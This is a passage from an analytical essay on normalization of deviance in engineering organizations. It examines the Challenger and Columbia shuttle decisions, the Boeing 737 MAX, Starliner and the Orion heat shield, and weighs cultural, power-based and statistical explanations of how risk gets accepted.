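The best evidence against an honest mistake is the testimony of Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, and Allan McDonald, the company's representative in Florida. While his colleagues in Utah were off the line, McDonald warned the NASA managers beside him that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the motor's qualified range. After Thiokol changed its recommendation, he argued for a delay again, adding that there was ice on the launch pad and that the ships sent to recover the boosters were struggling in high seas. The managers told him it was not his concern.

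So those managers knew that a senior man at Thiokol thought the launch was dangerous. That does not mean they agreed with him. The testimony gives this picture of where people stood by the end of the night:

| Person | Position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, Thiokol engineers | Against | Cold would slow the primary O-ring |
| Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida | Against | The motor was not qualified for such cold |
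| Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering | For, after first opposing | He could not prove that the motor would fail |
| Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol manager in Utah | For | An O-ring with a deep cut had still sealed |
| Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager | For | The data did not change the existing case for flying |
| George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of engineering | For, if Thiokol agreed | The secondary O-ring would be in place to seal |
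| Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich | For | They did not know about the dispute |

According to Vaughan, the engineers were not unanimous, because the eight whom the Commission never called favoured launching. Boisjoly heard no engineer speak in favour of it, but he was describing the room in Utah, and he acknowledged that some people had since said they supported the decision.

McDonald's warning was also less clear to the managers than it looks now. Mulloy and Hardy both recalled that, just before the private discussion, McDonald asked Thiokol to consider Hardy's point about the secondary O-ring. Hardy took this as a mild argument for launching.

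Boisjoly was the engineer who fought hardest against the launch, but his testimony supports Vaughan about the earlier years. He had a technical reason for accepting those flights. According to one of his charts that night, an O-ring could keep contact with the metal for the first 170 milliseconds. He called this "my comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances", by which he meant conditions like those of earlier flights.

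Vaughan argues that the night before the launch followed the same pattern as earlier decisions. People treated the unprecedented cold as one more anomaly and judged it by the beliefs and rules they had built up over years of flying. This explains why Mulloy could listen to the whole presentation without changing his mind. It does less to explain why Thiokol, in Utah, reversed its recommendation not to launch. No earlier flight had come close to 31°F, so there was no precedent to extend. Thiokol's engineers and managers did not reach a shared view, and the reversal took half an hour. Boisjoly said that nobody polled him or asked him to help with the final chart. The Commission's finding that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer fits these events better than a theory of gradual agreement between engineers and managers.

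Lund's testimony suggests that both explanations are partly right. Lund recalled that when Hardy said he was appalled, "that made me ponder of what I'd missed". The customer's displeasure seems to have made him doubt his own analysis. He may have sincerely changed his mind, and he might never have done so if Marshall had accepted his first answer. Mason, however, said Hardy's remark made little difference to him, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider.

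### Culture or power?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies are so complex and tightly connected that accidents are inevitable, but he did not think Challenger was one of those accidents. In an afterword to the 1999 edition, he objected that Vaughan had explained the launch by culture, when in his view managers had used their organizational power to overrule the engineers.

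Other scholars have made similar complaints about safety research in general. *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009) argues that using culture to explain disasters "obscures the different interests and power relations enacted in complex organizations". *There is safety in power, or power in safety* (Dekker and Nyce, 2013) adds that researchers often call for shared concern and better norms without asking who decides the norms. In the teleconference, Marshall could reject Thiokol's reasoning and expect a new answer, but Thiokol, which depended on Marshall for its contract, could not do the same.

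The objection is less damaging to Vaughan than it first seems, because the culture of production she describes begins with decisions by the White House and Congress to cut NASA's budget. She also borrows the phrase "servants of power" to describe how engineers learn to serve their employers' interests. Silbey lists her alongside Perrow among the sociologists more sceptical about safety culture.

Still, some of the power was in the room, although Vaughan places most of it in Washington. One engineer told investigators that he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, but "I'm not of that grade structure or anything". Vaughan sees this as an example of how engineers are trained to accept hierarchy. Perrow could quote the same sentence as evidence that junior people lacked the power to stop a launch.

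Dekker and Nyce offer a way to combine the two readings. They argue that bosses have and use power, but that power is also built into the procedures an organization uses to decide what is safe. The demand that Boisjoly quantify his concern followed a normal rule of NASA's engineering culture, and that night it helped the people who wanted to launch.

The disagreement matters for prevention. If the problem is only a shared belief, encouraging people to speak up might help. Dekker and Nyce doubt that this is enough. They point out that hospitals train junior surgeons to question senior ones, but the juniors still need letters of recommendation from those seniors to advance.

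### Fine-tuning until something breaks

Eight years before Vaughan's book, the management scholars William Starbuck and Frances Milliken published another explanation that didn't involve wrongdoing, *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988). Engineers build in safety margins because they cannot know exactly how much strength a system needs. When the system keeps working, the margins start to look wasteful, and managers responsible for cost and schedule trim them. Each success seems to justify trimming a little more, and since nobody knows where the limit is, the trimming continues until something fails.

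*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of the idea, the researcher Heimann's argument that organizations with dangerous technology start out most afraid of approving something unsafe. Accidents are then rare, so people begin to notice the cost of precautions that seem unnecessary. They relax their standards until there is a major failure.

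Fine-tuning and normalization of deviance have a lot in common, and one booster manager's remark could support either theory. Sedlar and colleagues quote the manager as saying after the accident that erosion had been accepted and expected, so it no longer counted as an anomaly: "We'd be taking essentially the same risk on Jan. 28" as on every flight since the first damage.

In fine-tuning, managers cut a margin on purpose to save money or time, whereas in Vaughan's account, engineers and managers together find reasons to accept hardware that behaves unexpectedly. The O-ring history fits Vaughan better. Nobody set out to make the joint cheaper or weaker, and NASA enlarged the O-rings and strengthened the leak check. The division between cautious engineers and thrifty managers is also hard to find in the years before the launch. One NASA manager told Vaughan, "We are all engineers by training".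 Alaska Airlines is a much better example of fine-tuning, because people there deliberately lengthened a greasing interval that seemed too cautious.

On the night before the launch, however, the division Starbuck and Milliken describe between engineers and managers is quite clear. Mason told Lund to swap his engineering hat for a management hat, and the recommendation changed.

### Does the explanation excuse anyone?

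Vaughan sent her draft to the NASA and Thiokol people she had interviewed. Most offered minor corrections, and several thanked her for helping them understand what they had done. Only Boisjoly objected to the interpretation, telling her angrily, "You make us sound like puppets." The others' agreement is weak evidence that she was right, because her account clears them of misconduct. Boisjoly had less to gain from her account, since the Commission's version already treated him well.

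His complaint is part of a wider worry that if the whole organization caused an accident, nobody is responsible for it. Dekker and Nyce discuss an analysis of the shuttle accidents by the scholar Feldman, who agrees with much of the organizational explanation but still calls on individual engineers to do better. Feldman wants engineering societies to impose a duty to prevent harm and to punish engineers who breach it, if necessary by taking away their licences.

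Dekker and Nyce object that this asks individuals to make up for the failings of their institutions. At Thiokol, Boisjoly and Thompson argued until they saw that nobody was listening. It might also have left the engineers who stayed silent when a Marshall manager asked for any disagreement most exposed to punishment, which would have been odd because they had less authority than almost anyone else involved.

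But an organizational explanation does not have to excuse everyone. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought after the first call that Thiokol was asking for a delay. He recommended that the centre's director, William Lucas, join the later teleconference, and that his own boss, Stanley Reinartz, alert Aldrich. Reinartz told Lucas about the concern but did not recall passing on Lovingood's recommendation, and he did not alert Aldrich. When a commissioner asked, Reinartz confirmed that he was the person who had decided not to take the matter up a level.

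Another commissioner, General Donald Kutyna, compared this to an airliner, saying that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether the wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. Mulloy answered that he had told Lucas at about five in the morning. But Lucas was not in the launch decision chain and thought the matter was settled because he had seen Thiokol's signed recommendation.

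Reinartz may have sincerely believed that the problem was solved. But a colleague had suggested a better course at the time, and following it would have taken only a phone call. It is reasonable to blame him for not making that call and still accept Vaughan's explanation of why NASA was flying with damaged O-rings at all.

Vaughan's argument against simply replacing people is about prevention. She writes that the accident "might have been prevented" because its origins were systematic. If so, some of the responsibility belongs to the leaders who set NASA's budget and goals.

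### How far does the idea travel?

Sedlar and colleagues wanted to know whether normalization of deviance works the same way in other dangerous industries. In February 2021 they searched four academic databases for the term and for close variants such as "risk normalization". They found 147 papers and narrowed them to 33, leaving out those that discussed only the shuttle. Fourteen were about healthcare, nine about energy and processing industries, and the rest mostly about transport, firefighting and food production. One researcher coded the relevant passages and grouped them into themes after discussing them with the others.

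They ended up with seven components:

- people getting used to a risk
- production pressure
- badly designed procedures or workplaces
- leadership
- culture
- a lack of bad consequences
- the response to early warnings

They joined these into a loop. Pressure or an awkward procedure leads someone to take a shortcut, and nothing bad happens. The risk then seems smaller, so people repeat the shortcut until it becomes the normal way to work. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Only three of those papers discussed people getting used to risk, compared with eight of the nine on energy and processing.

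The review is a useful summary of the literature, but it is poor evidence that the loop exists. Most of the papers were conceptual or reused existing data. The researchers did not use a formal tool to judge the papers' quality, and they describe their own model as untested. They also made a small counting error, since 21 papers with secondary data and a "remaining 13" make 34, not 33.

A larger problem is that they searched for papers about normalization of deviance, so they were bound to find it in every industry they covered. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, cite the review as evidence that the process occurs consistently across industries, and take this to suggest that it is a feature of any organization managing risk under competition. The review cannot support that conclusion, because it shows only that researchers in many industries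 find the idea useful.

The meaning of the term also changed as it spread. Sedlar and colleagues define it mainly as a gradual acceptance of departures from standard procedure. In their examples, firefighters skip safety checks before entering a damaged building, and clinicians disconnect a patient's monitors before the patient is fully awake. These people break rules or cut corners, often for good reasons such as treating more patients, whereas NASA's engineers followed the rules and wrote everything down. The shortcuts look more like the practical drift that Scott Snook described. One railway example is closer to Vaughan's idea. On some routes, drivers see cautionary signals for the whole journey, so a warning becomes an ordinary part of the job.

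### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, faulty sensor data set off MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Barkett and colleagues treat the crashes as a case of normalization of deviance, but at least three different things went wrong.

Boeing's development of MCAS does look like gradual acceptance. Boeing first designed MCAS as a minor system that would act only in rare situations, when the nose was pitched steeply upward. During development, the company gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, so one bad reading could trigger it. Boeing judged each new version acceptable. But NASA engineers repeatedly saw damage on real flights and accepted it, whereas Boeing had no such run of MCAS failures before the first crash. The closest parallel came after that crash, when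 the MAX kept flying for more than four months while Boeing worked on a software fix.

The commercial pressure on Boeing was more open. Airbus had announced a competing aircraft, and modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new plane. Boeing also wanted the MAX certified as a variant of the existing 737 so that airlines wouldn't have to pay for simulator training, which gave it a strong reason to present MCAS as unimportant. Commercial pressure can just as easily lead a company to take a risk knowingly as to normalize it.

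The third problem fits Vaughan's theory worst, because structural secrecy involves no deliberate concealment and so cannot explain deception. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS. The two had learned that the software could now act at lower speeds but did not tell the FAA group that set pilot training requirements, which then left MCAS out of its final report. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.

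Barkett and colleagues do not discuss this agreement, and their summary does not fit easily with their diagnosis. They write that "Boeing's engineers knew the risks" and that the company's culture overrode their concerns under commercial pressure. If the people in charge also understood those risks, that would be closer to amoral calculation. The MAX case probably involved both, with some gradual acceptance in the design of MCAS and some concealment in how Boeing presented it to the regulator.

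### Choosing cases after the disaster

Vaughan studied NASA because Challenger had been lost. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that their cases show "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure".

Studies of accidents can't show how often an accepted anomaly leads to an accident, because they leave out the accepted anomalies that ended harmlessly. Even if every major accident in an industry followed an anomaly that people had accepted, the chance that an accepted anomaly leads to an accident could still be one in ten or one in ten thousand. To know whether acceptance makes accidents more likely, you would also need to follow similar anomalies that people refused to accept.

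The harmless cases may be very common. Vaughan found the words "acceptable anomalies" on charts for other parts of the shuttle throughout the programme, and few of those parts caused a disaster. Sedlar and colleagues report that researchers in the oil and gas industry think shortcuts rarely cause serious safety problems and often help a company meet its targets. A new machine will always do some things its designers did not expect, and an organization that stopped for all of them could never fly it.

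Vaughan suggests that the gradual acceptance of anomalies is "part of all change" and applies the idea to failing marriages and to shifts in what the public finds shocking. If it is that common, finding it in an organization is weak evidence that a disaster is coming.

The missing cases are hard to collect. Vaughan could trace the O-ring decisions only because a presidential commission had the power to demand every document about the boosters. A company that has not had an accident seldom faces such a demand and has little reason to publish its list of accepted problems.

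Some details of the O-ring history look like better warnings than the mere fact that engineers accepted the damage. In 1985, for instance, gas eroded an O-ring by nearly twice the calculated maximum, and NASA kept flying. To know how good a warning this was, someone would have to count how often engineers saw a prediction fail that badly, carried on, and were fine, even though it seems obvious now that the erosion should have stopped the launches.

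## Why did the pattern return at NASA, with Columbia and later?

On February 1, 2003, seventeen years after Challenger, the shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had broken a hole in its left wing during launch, and hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry. NASA had seen debris damage since the first shuttle flight.

In its *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same kind of step-by-step acceptance that Vaughan had found in the O-ring records, and it used her term for it. Vaughan testified to the Board and then worked with its staff, so its agreement with her is not independent support for her theory. The counts, emails and transcripts the Board published are better evidence.

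### How foam strikes became a repair job

The shuttle's External Tank held liquid hydrogen at -423°F and liquid oxygen at -297°F. Workers covered it with foam, mostly an inch or two thick, to keep ice from forming on the outside. Ice could break off during launch and hit the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. The tiles that protected the orbiter's underside from the heat of re-entry were fragile, and a thumbnail could mark some of them. Panels of a harder material, reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), protected the front edges of the wings.

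The original standard allowed nothing to come off the critical part of the tank except what ordinary heating wore away. The orbiter's heat protection had to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a penny dropped from one foot.

Columbia's first flight, in April 1981, broke both requirements, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have struggled to clear the shuttle for flight if they had known how much debris the tank would shed. But Columbia had landed safely, and NASA kept flying while it worked on the foam. When Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, testified about Challenger in 1986, he used foam damage as an example of how well his programme managed risk.

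The Board found foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which it had images. On average, an orbiter came home with 143 dents in its tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across. Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a hand-shaped wedge where struts joined the tank to the orbiter. The ramp lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with pictures good enough to tell. NASA didn't notice two of those losses until the Board asked it to look through its old film.

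NASA first saw the ramp lose foam in June 1983, when a piece measuring 19 by 12 inches came off. NASA logged an In-Flight Anomaly, and the orbiter's managers closed it by reporting that they had repaired the tiles. Their paperwork did not mention preventing further foam loss.

After foam came off again in 1990, engineers poked small holes in nearby foam to let out trapped gas, which they thought was popping it loose. Tests after the Columbia accident suggested other causes. In 1992 a piece measuring 26 by 10 inches came off, and that flight returned with the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another closed its file because it did not consider foam loss a safety issue.

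NASA's definitions did not really support labeling foam loss an "accepted risk" or "no safety-of-flight issue." An accepted risk had to be well understood and unlikely to happen again. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant that a known and understood problem posed no threat to the crew or vehicle. Foam came off on most flights, and nobody fully understood why.

NASA's third label, "in-family", meant that the agency had seen a problem before, analysed it and understood it. Managers could apply the label even to behaviour outside the specified limits, if that behaviour had happened before and they specifically approved it. They used it for foam damage in 1993. The O-ring managers had judged new damage against their "experience base", and by the 1990s NASA had an official term for similar reasoning.

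After a shuttle returned from a November 1997 flight with 109 dents larger than an inch, NASA spent nine flights testing changes to the foam on another part of the tank. It then closed the anomaly because foam loss had fallen to an "acceptable level". According to the Board, that level was only what NASA had been used to before.

A much more frightening strike had occurred in December 1988, on the second flight after Challenger, when material from the nose of a booster hit the orbiter Atlantis. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm, and the commander, Robert Gibson, thought the orbiter looked as if someone had fired a shotgun at it. Atlantis landed with 707 dents and a missing tile. A thick aluminium plate happened to be behind the missing tile, and Gibson believed that hot gas might otherwise have burned through. NASA switched to a better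 material for the booster's nose and closed the matter.

### The warning in October 2002

On October 7, 2002, two flights before Columbia's last mission, a 4 by 5 by 12 inch piece broke off the left bipod ramp. It hit a ring on one of the boosters and left a three-inch-deep dent. NASA's photo analysts recommended logging an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier ramp loss it knew about.

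Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, chaired the meeting that decided not to classify the foam loss as an anomaly, which would have required an answer before the next launch. The tank's managers instead got an "action", an assignment to find the cause and propose a fix. Their deadline was December 5, after that launch, and it later slipped until after Columbia's flight.

NASA was then trying to show the White House and Congress that it could keep the International Space Station on schedule. It had promised to launch a section called Node 2 by February 19, 2004. Meeting that date would take ten flights in under 16 months, and headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to it. The next shuttle also had to collect the station's crew before they passed a 180-day limit in orbit.

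Senior managers denied undue schedule pressure, but workers disagreed, and the Board believed the workers. The Board was less certain that the pressure had affected the foam decision, writing only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" managers. One worker thought the pressure probably affected decisions subconsciously, which would be hard to prove but fits Vaughan's concept of a culture of production.

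At a Flight Readiness Review on October 31, the tank project had to justify flying again. It claimed in its charts that foam loss had never been a safety-of-flight issue and that the tank was safe to fly "with no new concerns (and no added risk)". It also wrongly claimed that the ramp's design had not changed. Even if all these claims had been true, "no added risk" would only have meant that the ramp was as likely to lose foam as before.

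Headquarters' safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the same area would not shed foam again. Its calculation left out three known losses and did not account for flights without pictures. The Board called the calculation "a sleight-of-hand effort". Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety at headquarters, questioned the tank project's reasoning. In response, the group changed the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk" and approved the launch.

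Columbia's readiness review documents did not discuss the foam. The rules required a discussion of open anomalies, but the foam problem had been classified only as an "action," not as an anomaly.

### Columbia's 16 days in orbit

Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, foam from the left bipod ramp hit its left wing. Photo analysts spotted the strike the next morning, but one camera had lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. The analysts had never seen such a large piece hit an orbiter so late in the climb.

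Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team. NASA's procedures called for a "Tiger Team" with defined duties and a link to the mission's managers, but nobody gave the group that status. Managers gave it a deadline of January 24 and little other guidance. They had recorded little concern about the strike on January 17, before the analysis began.

Boeing's analysts estimated that the foam had hit at about 511 miles per hour, which turned out to be remarkably accurate. To predict the damage to the tiles, they used a formula known as Crater:

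p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole, and L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the debris's speed straight into the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and T are the tile's strength and density. Doubling the debris's length and diameter doubles the predicted depth.

Engineers had checked the Crater program only against pieces of up to three cubic inches. The foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times that volume. The analyst who ran the program had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it here. Boeing had just moved this work from California to Houston, and the analyst did not consult the more experienced engineers in California.

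Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The team discounted this result because Crater ignored a denser layer at the bottom of each tile and had overestimated the damage in tests. But those tests had used tiny pieces of debris, so they gave little reason to expect an overestimate for a piece 400 times larger.

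For the RCC panels, the team used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted that debris would break through if it hit at more than 15 degrees, and one of the team's scenarios had foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees. Since foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that the panel would survive. Some were uncomfortable with this, but the team did no further analysis of the panels and spent most of its time on the tiles.

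The engineers knew that they were guessing and that photographs would help. NASA could ask the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit, and three requests for pictures went up through different channels:

- On January 17, Bob Page, who led the photo analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager in Florida.
- On January 21, Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, passed on his engineers' interest to Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager in Houston.
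- The same day, Rodney Rocha, NASA's co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team, emailed an engineering manager, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department, which started to prepare. On January 22, Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. None did, but she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew its request to the Defense Department about 90 minutes after making it. According to notes the Board obtained, Ham said nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage. The Board later worked out a rescue and repair plan that might have saved the crew.

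A contractor manager told the team's other co-chair, Pam Madera, that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked what this meant, most team members shrugged. The team had to show that the damage was bad before it could get the pictures it needed to find out how bad the damage was. The burden of proof had reversed, as it had the night before Challenger's launch.

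Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. The next day Mission Control told Columbia's commander and pilot about the strike, in case a reporter asked, and said there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

On January 24, the team presented its findings to Don McCormack, the manager of the mission's engineering support room. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. The team found no safety-of-flight issue but stressed how uncertain it was about the size of the foam, where it had hit, and whether Crater applied. An hour later, McCormack summarised this for Ham's team without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but the discussion soon turned to whether the damage would mean extra repairs after landing. The official minutes left out the foam strike.

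Ham's emails suggest that managers had not simply stopped seeing a danger. On January 21 she reread the October case for flying with foam loss and told Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". The next day, she asked whether NASA could say that foam was too light to cause dangerous damage. Austin replied "NO" and named the RCC panels among the most vulnerable places.

So the managers knew that foam could, in principle, destroy an orbiter. Ham also had a reason to play down the foam strike, because she was helping to manage the next launch and a new foam problem could delay it. But if she had thought this crew was in danger, refusing the pictures would not have protected the schedule, since losing Columbia would stop all flights. She more likely believed the damage was minor and didn't try very hard to check. Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist whom managers trusted, kept telling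 them it was only a repair problem, but he was not an expert on RCC.

The engineers also came to accept the official conclusion. On January 26, after Boeing finished its last case, Rocha wrote that there was no safety-of-flight issue. Several engineers agreed when a manager asked them the next day, although most still wanted pictures. Some team members later said they had feared ridicule for speaking up.

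### How similar were the two accidents?

| | Challenger | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Original standard | Hot gas should not touch the O-rings | The tank should shed no debris |
| First departure | Erosion on the second flight, 1981 | Damaged tiles on the first flight, 1981 |
| How NASA classified it | "Acceptable risk" | "In-family", "accepted risk" or a repair issue |
| Last major warning | Seal damage far beyond predictions, 1985 | Foam from the bipod ramp, October 2002 |
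| Schedule pressure | More launches each year | Node 2 by February 2004 |
| What senior managers missed | The engineers' objections to launching | How much the engineers wanted pictures |
| Safety staff | Absent from the teleconference | Present at meetings but passive |
| What engineers had to prove | That the cold would make a seal fail | That the damage was dangerous |

The two cases are very similar, but NASA had studied the O-rings more carefully than the foam. It had at least calculated a maximum depth of erosion and tested whether a seal could survive it. The Board found that NASA's assessments of foam lacked thorough engineering analysis.

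NASA also followed its rules less closely before the loss of Columbia than before the loss of Challenger. The Mission Management Team was supposed to meet every day during Columbia's flight, but met five times in 16 days. The Board found that NASA "has not followed its own rules and requirements on foam-shedding", whereas Vaughan had found that NASA made exceptions to its rules in an orderly way before Challenger.

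On the other hand, the final decisions about Columbia fit her theory better than those about Challenger. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, which looks like a use of power. NASA's managers also rejected advice about the foam, first from photo analysts who wanted the October loss logged as an anomaly and later from engineers who asked for pictures. But the managers already believed before the flight that foam was an acceptable risk, a view that had recently been approved, and the engineers who studied the strike also concluded it was not a safety-of-flight issue.

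The Challenger accident may have made managers less likely to take foam seriously. After a booster failure destroyed the shuttle, they watched the boosters and main engines closely. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, foam seemed a weak signal by comparison.

### What happened to the reforms after Challenger?

NASA made several of the changes the Presidential Commission had asked for. It redesigned the booster joint and did not fly the shuttle again for 32 months. It also moved control of the shuttle programme from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters in Washington, to prevent the communication failures that had contributed to Challenger. The shuttle stopped launching private satellites, which relieved some of the pressure to fly more often.

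NASA only partly carried out the reform of its safety staff. The Commission wanted a headquarters safety office with direct authority across the agency and independence from the programmes it checked. NASA created the office and added its signature to the certificate required for each launch. But the space centres kept their own safety staffs, which reported to the centres' directors and got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to oversee. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA had not changed it by 2003.

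In practice, NASA programmes decided how much safety work to pay for. At Johnson Space Center, one official represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety, and could end up reviewing his own work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought safety staff often had to choose between approving the programme's analysis and arguing with people who had far more information.

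Other reforms did not last through the 1990s. By 1991, some at NASA thought the agency had overreacted to Challenger and that the many layers of safety inspection cost too much. The shuttle's budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power over the following decade. The shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002.

In 1995 a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended less oversight by NASA. A standing panel of outside safety advisers warned that this "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". NASA took Kraft's advice and gave most of the shuttle's operations to a single contractor. It also cut tens of thousands of mandatory government inspection points.

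In 1996 NASA moved control of the shuttle programme from headquarters back to Johnson Space Center. O'Connor, who ran the programme at headquarters, argued that this would restore the flawed arrangement from before the Challenger accident. He lost the argument and resigned, but returned in 2002 as head of safety. During Columbia's final flight, a colleague asked him about getting pictures of the shuttle, and he left the decision to the shuttle's managers.

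NASA also had warning that the safeguards were weakening. In 1999 a team it had set up after several close calls reported that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify taking more risk, and that its safety staff was not independent enough.

Still, the budget cuts cannot have started the foam problem. In 1983 NASA closed its first bipod anomaly without fixing the cause, and by 1992, before most of the job losses, it had called foam damage an accepted risk. The cuts could help explain why nobody reversed these decisions, since they left fewer experienced people to question them. The schedule also left less time to do so.

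### Did it happen again with Starliner?

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the space station for NASA. Its first crewed flight, planned to last 8 to 14 days, launched in June 2024 with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard. Helium leaked from the propulsion system, and five of the small thrusters that steered the capsule failed as it approached the station. Ground tests suggested that overheated Teflon seals had blocked the flow of propellant, according to Particle News' *NASA Labels Boeing Starliner Test a Type A Mishap* (2026).

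Engineers had seen signs of both problems before the launch. They had found a small helium leak and judged it safe to fly with, and thrusters had failed on an uncrewed test flight in 2022.

In February 2026, NASA released the results of an independent investigation into Starliner's crewed flight test. The investigation blamed NASA's own leadership and culture as well as equipment failures (Astronomy, *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, 2026). NASA acknowledged in its announcement that Boeing had built Starliner but "NASA accepted it" (reprinted in Ex Terra, *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*). Boeing said that it had since made "significant cultural changes" (quoted in SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*).

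NASA also classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, along with Challenger and Columbia. The shared category doesn't mean that the causes were the same. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, criticised risk-tolerant decisions, weak oversight and advocacy for the programme. Flying again after earlier thruster failures looks like normalization of deviance. Advocacy is a little different, because people who badly want a programme to succeed may play down a danger they still recognise.

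Once Starliner was in orbit, NASA acted very differently than it had with Columbia. It studied the flight data, tested a thruster on the ground, and decided to bring the capsule home empty because engineers could not show well enough that it was safe. This time they did not have to prove that it would fail. Starliner landed safely in September 2024, after 93 days in space, and NASA brought the astronauts back on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

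### The Orion heat shield

Orion is the capsule NASA uses to send astronauts around the Moon. Its heat shield is made of Avcoat, a material that should char and wear away gradually during re-entry. On Artemis I, an uncrewed test flight in late 2022, pieces of the charred layer broke off instead. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) also describes unexpected melting and erosion in the bolts that join the capsule to the module behind it.

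NASA modified the bolts and added material to protect them from heat. But it kept the heat shield already fitted for Artemis II, the first crewed Artemis flight, and planned to change the Avcoat only for later missions. Critics, including the former astronaut and heat-shield researcher Charles Camarda, saw a return to the thinking that preceded the shuttle accidents. A part had behaved in a way its design did not allow for, and NASA had analysed the problem and decided to put people on board anyway.

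NASA said it had found the cause and could avoid it. Avcoat gives off gas when it heats up. In the less permeable parts of the Artemis I shield, the gas could not escape, so pressure rose until the material cracked. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* explains that the more permeable parts did not lose char in the same way. The flight path had made the problem worse. Orion had used a "skip entry", dipping into the atmosphere and rising again before descending to Earth. During the skip, the outside of the shield cooled, but the inside stayed hot enough to keep producing gas.

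For Artemis II, NASA therefore shortened the distance covered during re-entry from 2,300 nautical miles to about 1,700, according to Starlust's *Artemis II heat shield vs Artemis I* (2026). NASA had a stronger case for flying than it ever had with the foam. Its explanation accounted for where the damage appeared and where it did not, and it changed the flight to reduce the cause instead of just citing the last safe landing. But Thiokol also had an explanation, a calculation and laboratory tests for O-ring erosion, and these proved inadequate when the seals behaved in a new way.

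Artemis II splashed down safely on April 10, 2026. *'It's 13 minutes of things that have to go right'* (Gioino, 2026) still called the heat shield faulty in its headline. The commander, Reid Wiseman, saw a little char loss near the shield's edge, and NASA (2026) described the loss as minimal in its first assessment. FOX 35 Orlando's *How did Artemis II's heat shield perform?* reported that the agency planned to take samples and X-ray the shield over the summer. By September, a headline read *It turns out that Orion's much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026).

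The crew's safe return is weak evidence about the risk, because even with a one-in-twenty chance of the shield failing and killing them, they would return safely 19 times out of 20. The shield's condition is better evidence. NASA's explanation of the char loss implied that the new path would reduce it, and it apparently did. That makes it more likely that NASA's engineers were right about the cause, though a single flight cannot show how the shield would perform on a different path or with a worse batch of Avcoat.

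The critics also objected to how NASA made the decision, and even an undamaged shield would not show that the process was sound. Judging that complaint would require knowing how much char loss NASA predicted before the flight, how much it would have considered too dangerous, and how it dealt with engineers who disagreed. Normalization takes repeated decisions, and Artemis II was only the first crewed flight after the damage. If later Orion shields lose char too, it will matter whether NASA judges the loss against the original design or against the small loss on Artemis II.

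## Why does a run of safe outcomes mislead competent people?

Few engineers would treat the safe return of Artemis II, a single flight, as proof of anything. By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, and Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, pointed to that record when he rejected Thiokol's temperature limit. Barkett and colleagues write that each uneventful flight had made the next approval easier. The record justified some reassurance, but 24 safe flights are much weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

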